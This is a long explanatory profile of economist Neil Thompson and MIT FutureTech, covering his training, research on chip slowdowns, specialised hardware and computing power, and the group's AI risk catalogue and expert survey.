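# Neil Thompson: economist of computing and director of MIT FutureTech

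## Who is Neil Thompson, and what training came before MIT?

Neil Thompson is an economist of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His field is innovation economics, the study of how new technologies arise, spread, and affect firms and growth. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson* page lists him as a principal research scientist at both the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the Initiative, which is part of the business school, MIT Sloan. He directs FutureTech, a group of more than 110 researchers who study what drives progress in computing and AI and how that progress affects the economy.

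People who follow AI read this work mainly for its measurements. Thompson was one of nine authors of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which is among the selected publications on the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Neil Thompson* page. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that give the same result with less calculation. In May 2026 he and his co-authors used data on 809 language models to ask whether the leading developers have better methods than everyone else or just more computing power. The answer matters outside economics because a government can count and restrict chips far more easily than it can restrict ideas. MIT Sloan's *Neil Thompson* page links to a WIRED report on a study by Thompson and colleagues, in which the best AI models solved about 2 percent of a set of theoretical problems in physics, statistics and economics in 2024, and about 35 percent in 2026.

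### Queen's, London and a run of employers

Thompson studied at Queen's University in Canada from 1997 to 2001, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2025), which printed the dates when he spoke at its World Summit. Every version of his biography lists physics. Some add economics, some add international development, and the Initiative on the Digital Economy lists all three. He probably earned two degrees, one in physics and one, with honours, in economics and international development, as listed in Coursalytics' *Neil Thompson*, a profile in a third-party directory of business-school teachers.

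Thompson then did a master's in economics at the London School of Economics in 2003–2004. MIT CSAIL's *Neil Thompson* page lists a British Council Chevening scholarship in 2003, which fits those dates. Chevening is the British government's scheme for bringing foreign graduates to the country, usually for a one-year master's.

That leaves two gaps, from 2001 to 2003 and from 2004 to 2007, when Thompson could have held several other jobs. According to MIT's biographies, he worked before academia at the consulting firm Bain & Company, the United Nations, the World Bank, the Canadian Parliament and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Only the Bain job can be tied to a date. He won a company award there in 2007 for "Greatest Team Impact for the Client", so he was at Bain that year or shortly before. The public biographies include no years, job titles or descriptions of the work for the United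 Nations, the World Bank or Parliament, so each job could have lasted a summer or a couple of years.

Thompson almost certainly worked at Livermore during his doctorate, so the job does not fill the gaps. Coursalytics lists him as an economic researcher there from 2008 to 2010. The laboratory, east of San Francisco Bay, designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy and also does a good deal of civilian science. What Thompson did there has to be inferred. One clue is that Livermore's Industrial Partnerships Office, which deals with companies that want to use the laboratory's inventions, helped pay for a study of university patents that he worked on at Berkeley.

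The Initiative on the Digital Economy also lists "AMD" as an employer. This is probably Accelerated Medical Diagnostics, not the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices. Coursalytics lists Thompson as a business adviser to Accelerated Medical Diagnostics from 2008 to 2012 and a director from 2014, and it lists no chipmaker. Gust's *Accelerated Medical Diagnostics Inc*, a page for prospective investors, includes him on the team as an adviser from MIT Sloan.

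The company was a Livermore spinoff, according to Physics Today's *Livermore program accelerates cancer diagnostics* (2013), and its product tested whether a tumour would respond to a common chemotherapy drug. Doctors gave the patient a tiny dose of the drug tagged with radioactive carbon, took a biopsy a day later, and used the laboratory's accelerator to measure how much of the drug had bound to the tumour's DNA. Gust lists the company's founding date as November 2012, so if the 2008 date from Coursalytics is right, Thompson was advising the project before the company existed.

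### The Berkeley doctorate

Thompson entered the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley in 2007 and completed a PhD in business and public policy in 2012. During the doctorate, he also earned master's degrees in computer science and statistics. NDTV lists a master's in business from 2007 to 2009 as well. This was probably a stage of the PhD, since the curriculum vitae of another graduate of the programme also shows a master's degree partway through the doctorate (Cowgill, 2026).

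Despite its name, the degree is training in applied economics. Students learn the theory of how firms behave under competition and regulation, and then a lot of statistics, because they can rarely run experiments to answer their questions. Researchers can't assign patents to universities at random, for example, so they have to find records kept for another purpose and a comparison within them that separates cause from coincidence.

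A paper that Thompson wrote with one of his advisers is a good example. In *Does University Licensing Facilitate or Restrict the Flow of Knowledge and Research*, Mowery, Thompson and Ziedonis (2014) asked how other scientists respond when a university licenses the patent on a discovery to a company. A licence might draw them in by signalling that the area is promising, or it might keep them away because they fear legal action or because the company will no longer share its materials. The three researchers obtained the University of California's records of 11,341 inventions that its staff reported between 1997 and 2007, matched patents to the journal articles that described the same discoveries, and tracked citations to those articles before and after a licence.

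Citations generally went up, but they went down for discoveries that other scientists needed as inputs to their own experiments, such as cell lines or engineered mice. To identify these inputs, the authors looked for material transfer agreements, the contracts under which one laboratory sends biological material to another. They checked a random sample of 50 such agreements at Berkeley, and 98 percent covered things that fit the accepted definition of a research tool. Most scientists swap materials without a contract, though, so many research tools went uncounted, and the authors thought this made their estimate of the harm too low. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, since a scientist may cite a mouse that no company would sell at an affordable price.

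The paper appeared four years later as *University licensing and the flow of scientific knowledge* (Thompson, Ziedonis and Mowery, 2018). An early version may well be the work on academic intellectual property that won a best paper award at the Academy of Management's 2012 meeting, since Mowery and his co-authors thank the audience there for comments. Thompson also held a Robert Noyce Fellowship in 2012. Noyce co-founded Intel, but CSAIL's list of awards does not include the awarding body.

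Thompson, in *Moore’s Law goes Multicore*, an early draft from the dissertation research, thanks four PhD advisers:

- David Mowery works on technology policy and the history of high-technology industries. Mowery (2011) is a chapter on how federal policy shaped American semiconductors, computers and software, and Mowery and Ziedonis (2015), in *Markets versus spillovers in outflows of university research*, compare the routes by which academic findings reach firms.
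- Lee Fleming studies invention itself, in particular how inventors recombine existing components, mostly through patent records.
- Brian Wright is an agricultural economist who has compared patents, prizes and research contracts as ways to pay for invention.
- Bronwyn Hall is an econometrician of research spending, patents and firm productivity, and helped to build the patent citation data on which much of the field relies.

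Between them they covered the economics and the statistics. For the engineering Thompson went across campus.

### The Parallel Computing Lab and the trouble with chips

The Berkeley Parallel Computing Lab opened in 2008 with money from Intel and Microsoft. In the same draft, Thompson thanks three of its computer scientists, Jim Demmel, Kurt Keutzer and David Patterson, for letting him be part of the lab. Demmel works on algorithms for large numerical calculations, Keutzer on chip design and parallel software, and Patterson on processor architecture. Chipmakers had stopped making single processors much faster, an industrial problem with large economic consequences, so the lab's members wanted ordinary programmers to be able to write software that runs on many processors at once.

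Berkeley researchers had made the case in a 2006 paper that became known as "The Berkeley View". In Berkeley Lab's *The MANYCORE Revolution*, one of them tells supercomputer users that "we're all going to have to get on the parallelism crazy train."

Moore's Law began with a 1965 observation by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. It is now usually stated as the number of transistors doubling about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a processor works by turning these switches on and off. Over some fifty years the number of transistors on a chip rose 500,000-fold, according to the abstract of *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023). *Measuring Moore's Law* estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20 to 30 percent a year for much of that period.

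People often use "Moore's Law" to mean both more transistors on a chip and faster chips. Pethokoukis and Thompson (2022) distinguish the two in *The End of Moore’s Law and the Future of Computers*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute. Fitting more transistors on a chip is a matter of geometry. Speed depends on how many operations the chip performs each second, which is limited by heat, because a chip that switches faster gives off more heat and will eventually melt. Smaller transistors gave off less heat, so engineers could increase the speed with each generation.

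Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues had worked out the arithmetic in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Each transistor now takes half the area, so twice as many fit. Capacitance falls to 0.7, the voltage can fall to 0.7 as well, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Multiply these together (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4) and each transistor uses about half the power it did. Twice as many transistors at half the power each means a chip that runs 40 percent faster and no hotter.

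In the early 2000s, designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because at low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off completely and leaks current even when idle. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking transistors and speeding them up as before leaves the power of each one unchanged. Twice as many then fit in the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles. Clock speeds stalled at around 3 gigahertz, or three billion cycles a second, in 2004 and 2005, and Thompson said in 2022 that the chips in new computers ran at about the same speed. He told Pethokoukis that chip performance had improved by 52 percent a year at its peak and, by one measure, was now improving by 3.5 percent a year. Performance doubles in twenty months at the earlier rate and in twenty years at the later one.

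Transistors went on shrinking, and the manufacturers had to find another use for them. They turned to multicore chips, as the National Academies' *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) describes: chips that gain power from several processors, or cores, side by side. The catch is in the software. A faster processor speeds up every program on the machine, including old ones that nobody has touched for years, but a second core does nothing for a program that works through its steps one after another. Somebody must rewrite the program so that the cores can share the work, and some work does not divide. If a fraction p of a program can be split among n cores, the best possible gain in speed is

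1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With eight cores, a program that is half divisible runs at most 1.8 times as fast. Even at nine-tenths divisible the figure is 4.7.

Those chips mattered to an economist because so much else depended on them. Computers are a standard example of a general purpose technology, as are steam power and electricity. Such a technology is used across the economy, and improvements to it set off further innovation in the fields that use it. A better computer helps banks, airlines, drug companies and the people who design the next computer. Wide use also brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of improvement. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, point out that early computers did only narrow sets of calculations, and they credit economics as well as engineering for the universal chips that came later.

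Thompson cited one estimate to Pethokoukis that information technology accounts for about a third of the growth in labour productivity since the 1970s. But he added that Moore's Law had been so steady that economists had trouble measuring its effect on the rest of the economy. They had no before and after to compare until the stall of 2004–2005, which Thompson made a subject of his dissertation.

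## How did an innovation economist come to study computer chips?

Thompson came to study chips because of a measurement problem. An economist can't learn what better computers do for firms just by comparing firms that buy a lot of computing with firms that buy little, because well-run firms tend to buy more and would probably do better anyway. The stall in processor speeds offered a way around this problem. It affected every firm at about the same time, hardly any of them had helped cause it, and some had far more to lose than others.

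A firm's loss depended on its software. Gaudin (2008), in *Software Holding Back Spread of Multicore Chips*, described how Brian Dykstra bought servers with four-core processors for his digital forensics company. His software could use only one core, so the other three sat idle. A company whose programs already split their work across cores would have gained much more from the same servers.

Thompson's dissertation used that difference as a test. He followed Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007, a few years on either side of the change, and surveyed computer scientists to find out which software could split its work among processors. He could then compare firms by how well their software suited the new chips. His MIT Sloan page lists a separate 2012 paper on building that measure, *Firm Software Parallelism*.

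The outcome was total factor productivity, the output that labour and capital do not explain. Economists often write a firm's output as

Y = A × L^α × K^β

where L is labour, K is capital, and the exponents give how strongly output responds to each. Total factor productivity is A, whatever is left once labour and capital have had their share. The test is whether A grew faster after the switch in firms with suitable software than in the others, compared with the gap in growth before it. A boom that lifts every firm equally drops out of that comparison.

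Firms with ill-suited software gained much less from later chip improvements, according to the summary of *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law*. Thompson told Pethokoukis that productivity in "a whole bunch of firms" rose more slowly because of the stall. He later made a stronger claim in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which cites the earlier study as showing that better use of modern chips could explain a substantial fraction of firms' productivity growth after 2005.

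The causal argument depends on firms not having expected the change. If they had, the well-run ones would have bought suitable software in advance, and the comparison would reflect good management. But the industry itself did not foresee the change, so a Swedish firm that chose its software in 2001 can hardly have done so. David Patterson, one of the Berkeley computer scientists who had let Thompson into their lab, liked to show audiences the old forecasts. As late as 2005, according to Berkeley Lab, the industry roadmap had chips running at well above 20 gigahertz by 2013, while actual chips were stuck at around 3.

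Still, the firms did not choose their software at random. A firm that ran highly parallel programs in 2001 probably had better engineers than one with an old accounting package, and it may have been pulling ahead already. Comparing growth before and after 2005 accounts for a steady lead, but not for one that widened around then for some other reason. Because A is a remainder, it also includes anything else that helped technically able firms in those years, such as cheaper broadband.

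The study also covers a short period. Firms then replaced their computers about every four years, so many would still have had single-core machines in 2007, and the study may understate the eventual harm. The harm may instead have faded later as software makers caught up. Comparing firms also does not measure how much the whole economy lost, since even the firms that did best might have done better with faster processors.

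### Wikipedia and patents at MIT Sloan

After Berkeley, Thompson became an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at MIT Sloan, where he co-directed the Experimental Innovation Lab (X-Lab). With Douglas Hanley, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, he ran an experiment that did not depend on an unexpected change in an industry.

In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested whether Wikipedia influences research or only reflects it. Ideas that appear in Wikipedia tend to appear in journals, but that could be because both cover the same discoveries. So the two economists commissioned PhD students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics missing from Wikipedia. In January 2015 they posted a randomly chosen half and held back the rest as controls, according to Zastrow (2017). If journal papers on the posted topics then became more similar to the articles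 than papers on the other topics did, Wikipedia was the likely cause.

Thompson and Hanley looked at wording because counting citations would have missed most of Wikipedia's influence. Many universities, including MIT, warn students not to cite Wikipedia, and a chemist who learns something there will usually cite the original paper. According to AcaWiki's *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, they had Wikipedia's complete edit history and the full text of articles since 1995 from more than 2,000 journals.

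The new articles drew an average of 4,400 views a month each, according to MIT CSAIL, and influenced what chemists wrote. Thompson and Hanley also found a correlation across thousands of existing Wikipedia articles and judged about a third of it causal. The effect was stronger in developing countries, where scientists may have less access to journals. *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017) quotes Hanley recommending the method to funding agencies as very cheap. The paper won the DRUID conference's best paper award in 2018. The trial was small and limited to one science, though, and the change in wording shows that chemists had absorbed the articles but doesn't show that their chemistry improved.

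Thompson's patent work with Jeffrey Kuhn is about how to measure a patent's scope, meaning how much it stops other people from doing. They count the words in the first claim, the sentence that defines the invention. More words usually mean a narrower patent, because a rival infringes only by copying every element the claim lists. Inventors with important discoveries may seek broader patents, so a simple comparison of broad and narrow ones would mislead. To avoid this problem, Kuhn and Thompson used differences between patent examiners, some of whom make applicants narrow their claims more than others do. Applicants have little say in which examiner they get.

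In the chip study, the Wikipedia trial and the patent work, Thompson looked for cases that differed in ways the people involved had not chosen. The trial is the strongest of the three because he and Hanley did the randomising themselves.

### When universal chips lose their lead

The multicore study was about firms that had to take whatever chips the industry made. In 2018 Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, a graduate student at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, asked what happens when some buyers can switch to specialised chips, which do fewer kinds of calculation but do them better. They described a "decline" of computers as a general purpose technology, meaning that users no longer share one kind of chip, so an improvement to one kind no longer helps everybody. They do not expect computers to lose any abilities.

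Thompson and Spanuth compare chips with electric motors. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 home motor that a household could attach to one appliance after another. A sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The universal motor never improved fast enough to be both cheap and powerful, and today each appliance has its own motor. Universal processors did improve fast enough for about three decades.

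The growth rates that Thompson cites show how much the pace matters. Suppose a specialised chip is ten times as fast as a universal one, and then stands still while universal chips improve by a fraction g each year. They catch up after

ln(10) / ln(1 + g) years.

A tenfold improvement takes about 5.5 years at the peak rate of 52 percent a year. It takes 11.6 years at 22 percent, which Thompson and Spanuth give as the rate after 2005, and about 67 years at 3.5 percent, the rate Thompson gave in 2022. A buyer in the 1990s could wait two generations of universal chips for a better one, but hardly anyone will wait 67 years.

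That leaves out price. A specialised chip sells in smaller numbers, so each one carries more of the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth put that cost at about $30 million, even with older manufacturing technology, and the cost of making each chip at about $50. If a universal chip improves by λ a year, and T is the number of years for which a buyer could keep buying new universal chips for the price of one specialised chip, then the specialised chip pays off when its speed advantage is more than

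((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ)).

This is the average performance of the universal chips over those years, relative to where they started. In a production run of 167,000 specialised chips, the design cost comes to about $180 each, so a chip costs $230, against roughly $100 for a universal one. The same money buys 2.3 universal chips, which last about nine years if they are used one after another for four years each. If performance per dollar improves by 48 percent a year, as it did in 2000–2004, the universal chips average about ten times their starting performance, so a specialised chip that is ten times as fast breaks even. At 8 percent, the rate for 2008–2013, the same chip breaks even with a run of 27,000. For a chip that is only twice as fast, the break-even run falls from about a million at the higher rate to 81,000 at the lower one.

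The model is less reliable for small production runs. In a run of 27,000, each specialized chip costs as much as nearly twelve universal chips, and the formula compares the two over some 46 years, longer than anyone keeps a processor. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact thresholds are less so. The cost of rewriting software also discourages buyers from switching, and those who have paid it will be slow to switch back. At the paper's estimate of $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million.

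Economists have disputed the 8 percent figure, which comes from an official price index. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* reports that Stephen Oliner, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, doubted it because engineering measures and performance tests showed no such slowdown. A change in how Intel priced its chips could have distorted the index. In a 2017 draft, Kenneth Flamm found signs of a slowdown in the prices of memory chips and made-to-order chips as well as Intel processors, and noted that the contrary evidence came mainly from Intel. So the slowdown was probably real, but the 8 percent figure may exaggerate it.

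Thompson and Spanuth expect the trend to reinforce itself. A leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion when they wrote, and $20 billion or more by Thompson's account in 2022. As users leave for specialised chips, fewer remain to pay for the next universal chip, which then improves more slowly and loses still more users. Some applications move into a "fast lane" with their own chips, while the rest stay in a "slow lane". An application stays in the slow lane if too few people need it, if its calculations don't suit specialised hardware, or if nobody can afford to rewrite its code.

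Graphics chips, or GPUs, are the paper's main example of specialisation. An Nvidia GPU of the time ran at about a third of the clock speed of an Intel server processor, but it could do 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for the Intel chip. Nearly every computer had a GPU for its screen, but few programmers used one for anything else until Nvidia's CUDA made that easier. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, which ran on GPUs, won a well-known image recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 percent, down from 25.8 percent for the best entry a year earlier. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, then created a huge market for the chips.

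That success makes GPUs look less like specialised chips. Physicists, oil companies, banks and weather forecasters use them too, and the sales pay for better chips, which attract more users. Thompson and Spanuth credit the same cycle for the rise of the universal processor. GPUs have become a general platform for any work that divides into thousands of similar calculations, but they have not replaced ordinary processors, because most software cannot run on them. Even within AI, companies are still developing more specialised chips. Google built one that handles only neural networks, and Thompson told Pethokoukis in 2022 that Amazon and Tesla were also designing their own.

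The paper was right that computing would divide, but the "slow lane" may matter less than it warned, because faster chips for AI also benefit every industry that uses AI. Thompson said in the same interview that specialisation brings a one-time gain, with perhaps small improvements afterwards. That looks too pessimistic for a chip that sells on this scale.

### From the Sloan faculty to CSAIL

Thompson's job changed around the time he was writing about specialised chips. The 2017 draft of the Wikipedia paper and the version that he and Hanley prepared for the American Economic Association's 2018 meeting both list him at MIT Sloan and CSAIL. The November 2018 paper with Spanuth lists him at CSAIL and the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard. *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, an article from February 2019, describes him as a research scientist at CSAIL and a visiting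 professor at Harvard. He therefore probably left the Sloan faculty during 2018 and was visiting Harvard by that November. MIT News still listed him at both CSAIL and Sloan in June 2022, so he kept a tie to the business school.

At CSAIL he worked with Charles Leiserson, a computer scientist known for parallel algorithms and for making software run fast. Leiserson, Thompson and five colleagues published *There's plenty of room at the Top* in *Science* in June 2020. The title plays on a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who said there was plenty of room at the bottom, meaning that engineers could make things far smaller. With the room for shrinking components running out, the seven looked for gains in software, algorithms and hardware design. In *Life after Moore's Law*, PC Gamer brought the paper to a wider audience and pointed out that a cheap Intel processor from 2020 ran at close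 to the speed of a good one from 2012.

Their best-known example is matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and AI. Multiplying two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. A simple program in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, took about seven hours. The same method took 40 minutes in Java and nine minutes in C. Splitting the work among the machine's 18 cores, which Dykstra's software could not do, reduced the time to 70 seconds. Reorganising the calculation to keep the numbers in the processor's fast nearby memory cut it to under four seconds, and using instructions that handle several numbers at once cut it to 0.41 seconds. The last version was more than 60,000 times as fast as the first, on the same hardware.

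Few programs have that much to gain. Matrix multiplication is unusually regular and easy to divide into parts, and anyone who does a lot of it in Python already uses fast code written by experts. Leiserson and his co-authors expected the gains to be uneven and sporadic, and to shrink as programmers used up the easy ones.

Thompson and colleagues then used records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to measure how much computing power contributes to performance, counting it in operations instead of dollars. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in a chess program's rating, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster, and with three-day temperature forecasts that were better by a third of a degree. Each further gain of the same size takes another tenfold increase. That was affordable while chips were getting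 exponentially cheaper, but it becomes very expensive once they stop.

Across the five fields, computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. Programmers also got better over the same decades, so some of that share may be due to their improvement. The paper mentions a test indicating that a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single PC from 1994, a few years before IBM reached that level with a supercomputer.

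In *Semiconductors after Moore's Law*, Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues (2023) estimated that one year's improvements in chips are worth between $600 billion and $1 trillion to the US economy. The annual gain is much smaller, starting at $20 billion to $40 billion and rising by another $8 billion to $16 billion as other industries put the improvements to use. Nearly all of the total comes from assuming that the gains last forever and discounting future years at an implied rate of roughly 5 percent. At 10 percent, the total would be about half as large.

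## What is MIT FutureTech, and how does it work?

Thompson did the study of computing power in five fields with two research assistants, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso. They belonged to FutureTech, the research group he built at MIT after leaving the Sloan faculty. He founded it in 2019, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, while NDTV lists him as director since May 2021. Both dates may be right, because the later one may only mark when Thompson took the title. The research was already under way before 2021, since Lorica (2026) recalls in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* that Thompson came on his podcast in October 2020 to talk about a paper on the limits of deep learning.

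The group has raised more than $25 million since 2019, or roughly $230,000 over seven years for each of its 110 or so researchers. At an American university, that would hardly cover two years of full-time pay and overheads, so many of the researchers are probably students, part-timers or people with a main job elsewhere. Several of those who work on AI risk, for instance, also belong to the University of Queensland in Australia.

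FutureTech is part of both CSAIL and MIT Sloan, and about half its members are computer scientists and half are economists. Thompson described three lines of work to Lorica: what drives progress in AI, what effects AI will have, and what risks it brings. Economists need to know how fast the technology will improve to forecast wages or growth, and computer scientists who find a faster method can't tell from the method alone whether anyone will pay to use it.

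### Counting operations instead of dollars

The computing-power study is a good early example of what the mix of disciplines allows. Economists usually measure computing by what companies spend on it, but a chip that costs the same as last year's may do far more. They try to correct for quality, but the correction can be uncertain, as the dispute over the 8 percent figure shows. Thompson and his colleagues avoided this problem by counting operations, which requires people who understand the machines and the programs. Estimating how results improved as the number of operations grew is ordinary work for an economist.

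In simplified form, they fitted this line to the data for each field:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power. The 49 percent figure is for the field that the line fits worst, and the 94 percent figure is for the field it fits best. In weather forecasting, computing power rose about a trillionfold, or twelve tenfold increases. At a third of a degree per increase, that would make three-day forecasts about four degrees more accurate, if the relationship held throughout.

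A good fit is weak evidence that the computers caused the improvement, because any two things that rise for decades will seem to move together. In SciTechDaily's *Q&A*, Thompson gave two reasons to think they did. Before forecasters spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine, they test whether running their model longer gives better results. And when the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration suddenly increased its computing power by installing a bigger computer, its forecasts improved sharply.

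Both reasons are strongest for weather. The protein-folding estimate depends on five data points and the oil estimate on one company, BP. Oil companies also drill the easy wells first, so they need better computers just to keep finding oil at the same rate. A simple comparison may therefore understate how much the computers helped.

Thompson also pointed out that forecasters had to keep redesigning their programs to use 10 or 100 times more computing power, so the improvement in forecasts didn't come from the machines alone.

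### The people

Among the economists, Martin Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM, works on automation and on the chips behind AI. He and Thompson have traced the technical progress of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Wensu Li, a postdoctoral researcher, models how much of a task a firm can profitably automate. Matthias Mertens worked with Thompson on the study of 809 language models and on research into how AI's abilities spread across jobs.

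Jayson Lynch, a research scientist at CSAIL, and Hans Gundlach, a research assistant there, do more technical work. With Thompson and others, they developed SAGE, a method that improves a language model's reasoning by making it compete against itself, without training examples prepared by hand. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at FutureTech, works on AI risk.

### A catalogue of risks

In August 2024 FutureTech released the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks that other people had already described. Its partners included the University of Queensland, the Future of Life Institute and KU Leuven, a Belgian university, according to FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. The repository was meant to clear up confusion over terms such as "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government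 spying on its citizens.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) covers documents that classify AI risks in general and excludes those about one industry or one kind of risk. The researchers found 17,288 records and screened them with software that learns which are likely to be relevant. They stopped after 7,945, when further screening was unlikely to turn up much. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations added another 31 by the end of 2025.

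They copied out 1,725 risks from these 74 documents. To sort the risks, they tried existing classifications and adjusted them until they fit. One classification sorts risks by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it is caused before or after the system's release. The other sorts them by type of harm into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains.

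Many of the documents behind the database list the same dangers, so its 1,725 entries describe fewer than 1,725 different ones. Its counts are better read as a record of what people write about. About 62 percent of the classified risks arise after an AI system's release and 13 percent before it. Only two documents covered the welfare of AI systems, and 7 percent covered risks from several AI systems interacting.

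On average, a document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues counted gaps in published frameworks, most of them research papers, and did not examine what companies do. FM Magazine nevertheless reported a similar figure from the first version as a finding that companies overlook nearly two-thirds of the subdomains.

Thompson is the last of the ten authors, the usual place for the head of a research group, and the project's website lists him as supervisor. The repository is now part of the larger MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the initiative also tracks more than 1,400 AI incidents and analyses more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a newer database of more than 2,200 proposed ways to reduce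 the risks, taken from 47 frameworks.

Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The repository also leaves out how likely or severe each risk is, so it can't help a government or company decide which risks to deal with first.

### Asking the experts

To fill that gap, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

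For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world in which companies and governments take sensible, cost-effective precautions. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions it was still above 10 percent for five, and at least 5 percent for all of them. These are the averages for four of the risks with the highest severity scores:

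| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts could take "catastrophe" to mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths worth over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. A reader who takes "catastrophe" to mean mass death will probably find the percentages more alarming than the experts intended.

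The panel may also have been more worried than most people who know the field. The team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey, while others nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, though for a far worse event, defined in one case as including 800 million deaths.

The order of the top risks also doesn't mean much, because the average severity of the first five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts agreed more about who was exposed and who should act. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

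Thompson helped to conceive the study, supervised it and raised the money. Michael Noetel and Jess Graham did the analysis.

### What companies tell the public

The team next examined whether companies were responding. Nearly a third of the world's largest companies have not publicly acknowledged any AI risks, according to a press summary on Thompson's MIT Sloan page. Thompson presumably oversaw this work too, as supervisor of the risk project.

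A company may manage AI risk without mentioning it, or mention it while doing very little. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026), a separate study of British companies, suggests that the second case is common. Jaworski used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, but only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports contained anything substantive about it. The two studies cover different companies, so their totals aren't comparable. Still, the two-thirds of large companies that acknowledge AI risks are probably not all prepared for them.

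### Partners and independence

MIT FutureTech lists grants from the National Science Foundation, Accenture, IBM, the MIT-Air Force AI Accelerator, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Open Philanthropy. Lincoln Laboratory does defence research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of work on AI risk. The Initiative on the Digital Economy separately lists research partners, including Google, IBM, Amazon, Accenture, Microsoft and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Only IBM and Accenture are on both lists, so the other partners may supply data or staff time rather than money.

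Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power and AI, so they have an interest in what FutureTech finds about both. The group also advises governments, including through the National Science Foundation's National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, so a study that favoured a partner could affect policy.

FutureTech's closest partnership so far produced *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report on how scientists use AI. The report combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists. FutureTech developed the classification of scientific tasks that links these three sources. Fifteen of the 18 authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, including the three who led the research. The remaining authors are Thompson and two FutureTech colleagues, Joseph Emmens and Ana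 Trišović.

The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. That result is favorable to a company that sells AI, but the report also includes less favorable findings. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. If the seven-hour figure doesn't already subtract checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of the saved time checking gains just over five hours.

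Hall also notes that the team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. Anyone could repeat the survey with a better sample, but outsiders can't check the Gemini records without Google's help, because only Google holds them. The records also leave out scientists who use only other companies' chatbots. A partnership like this can shape research even if nobody alters the results, because the company's data determine which questions the researchers can answer.

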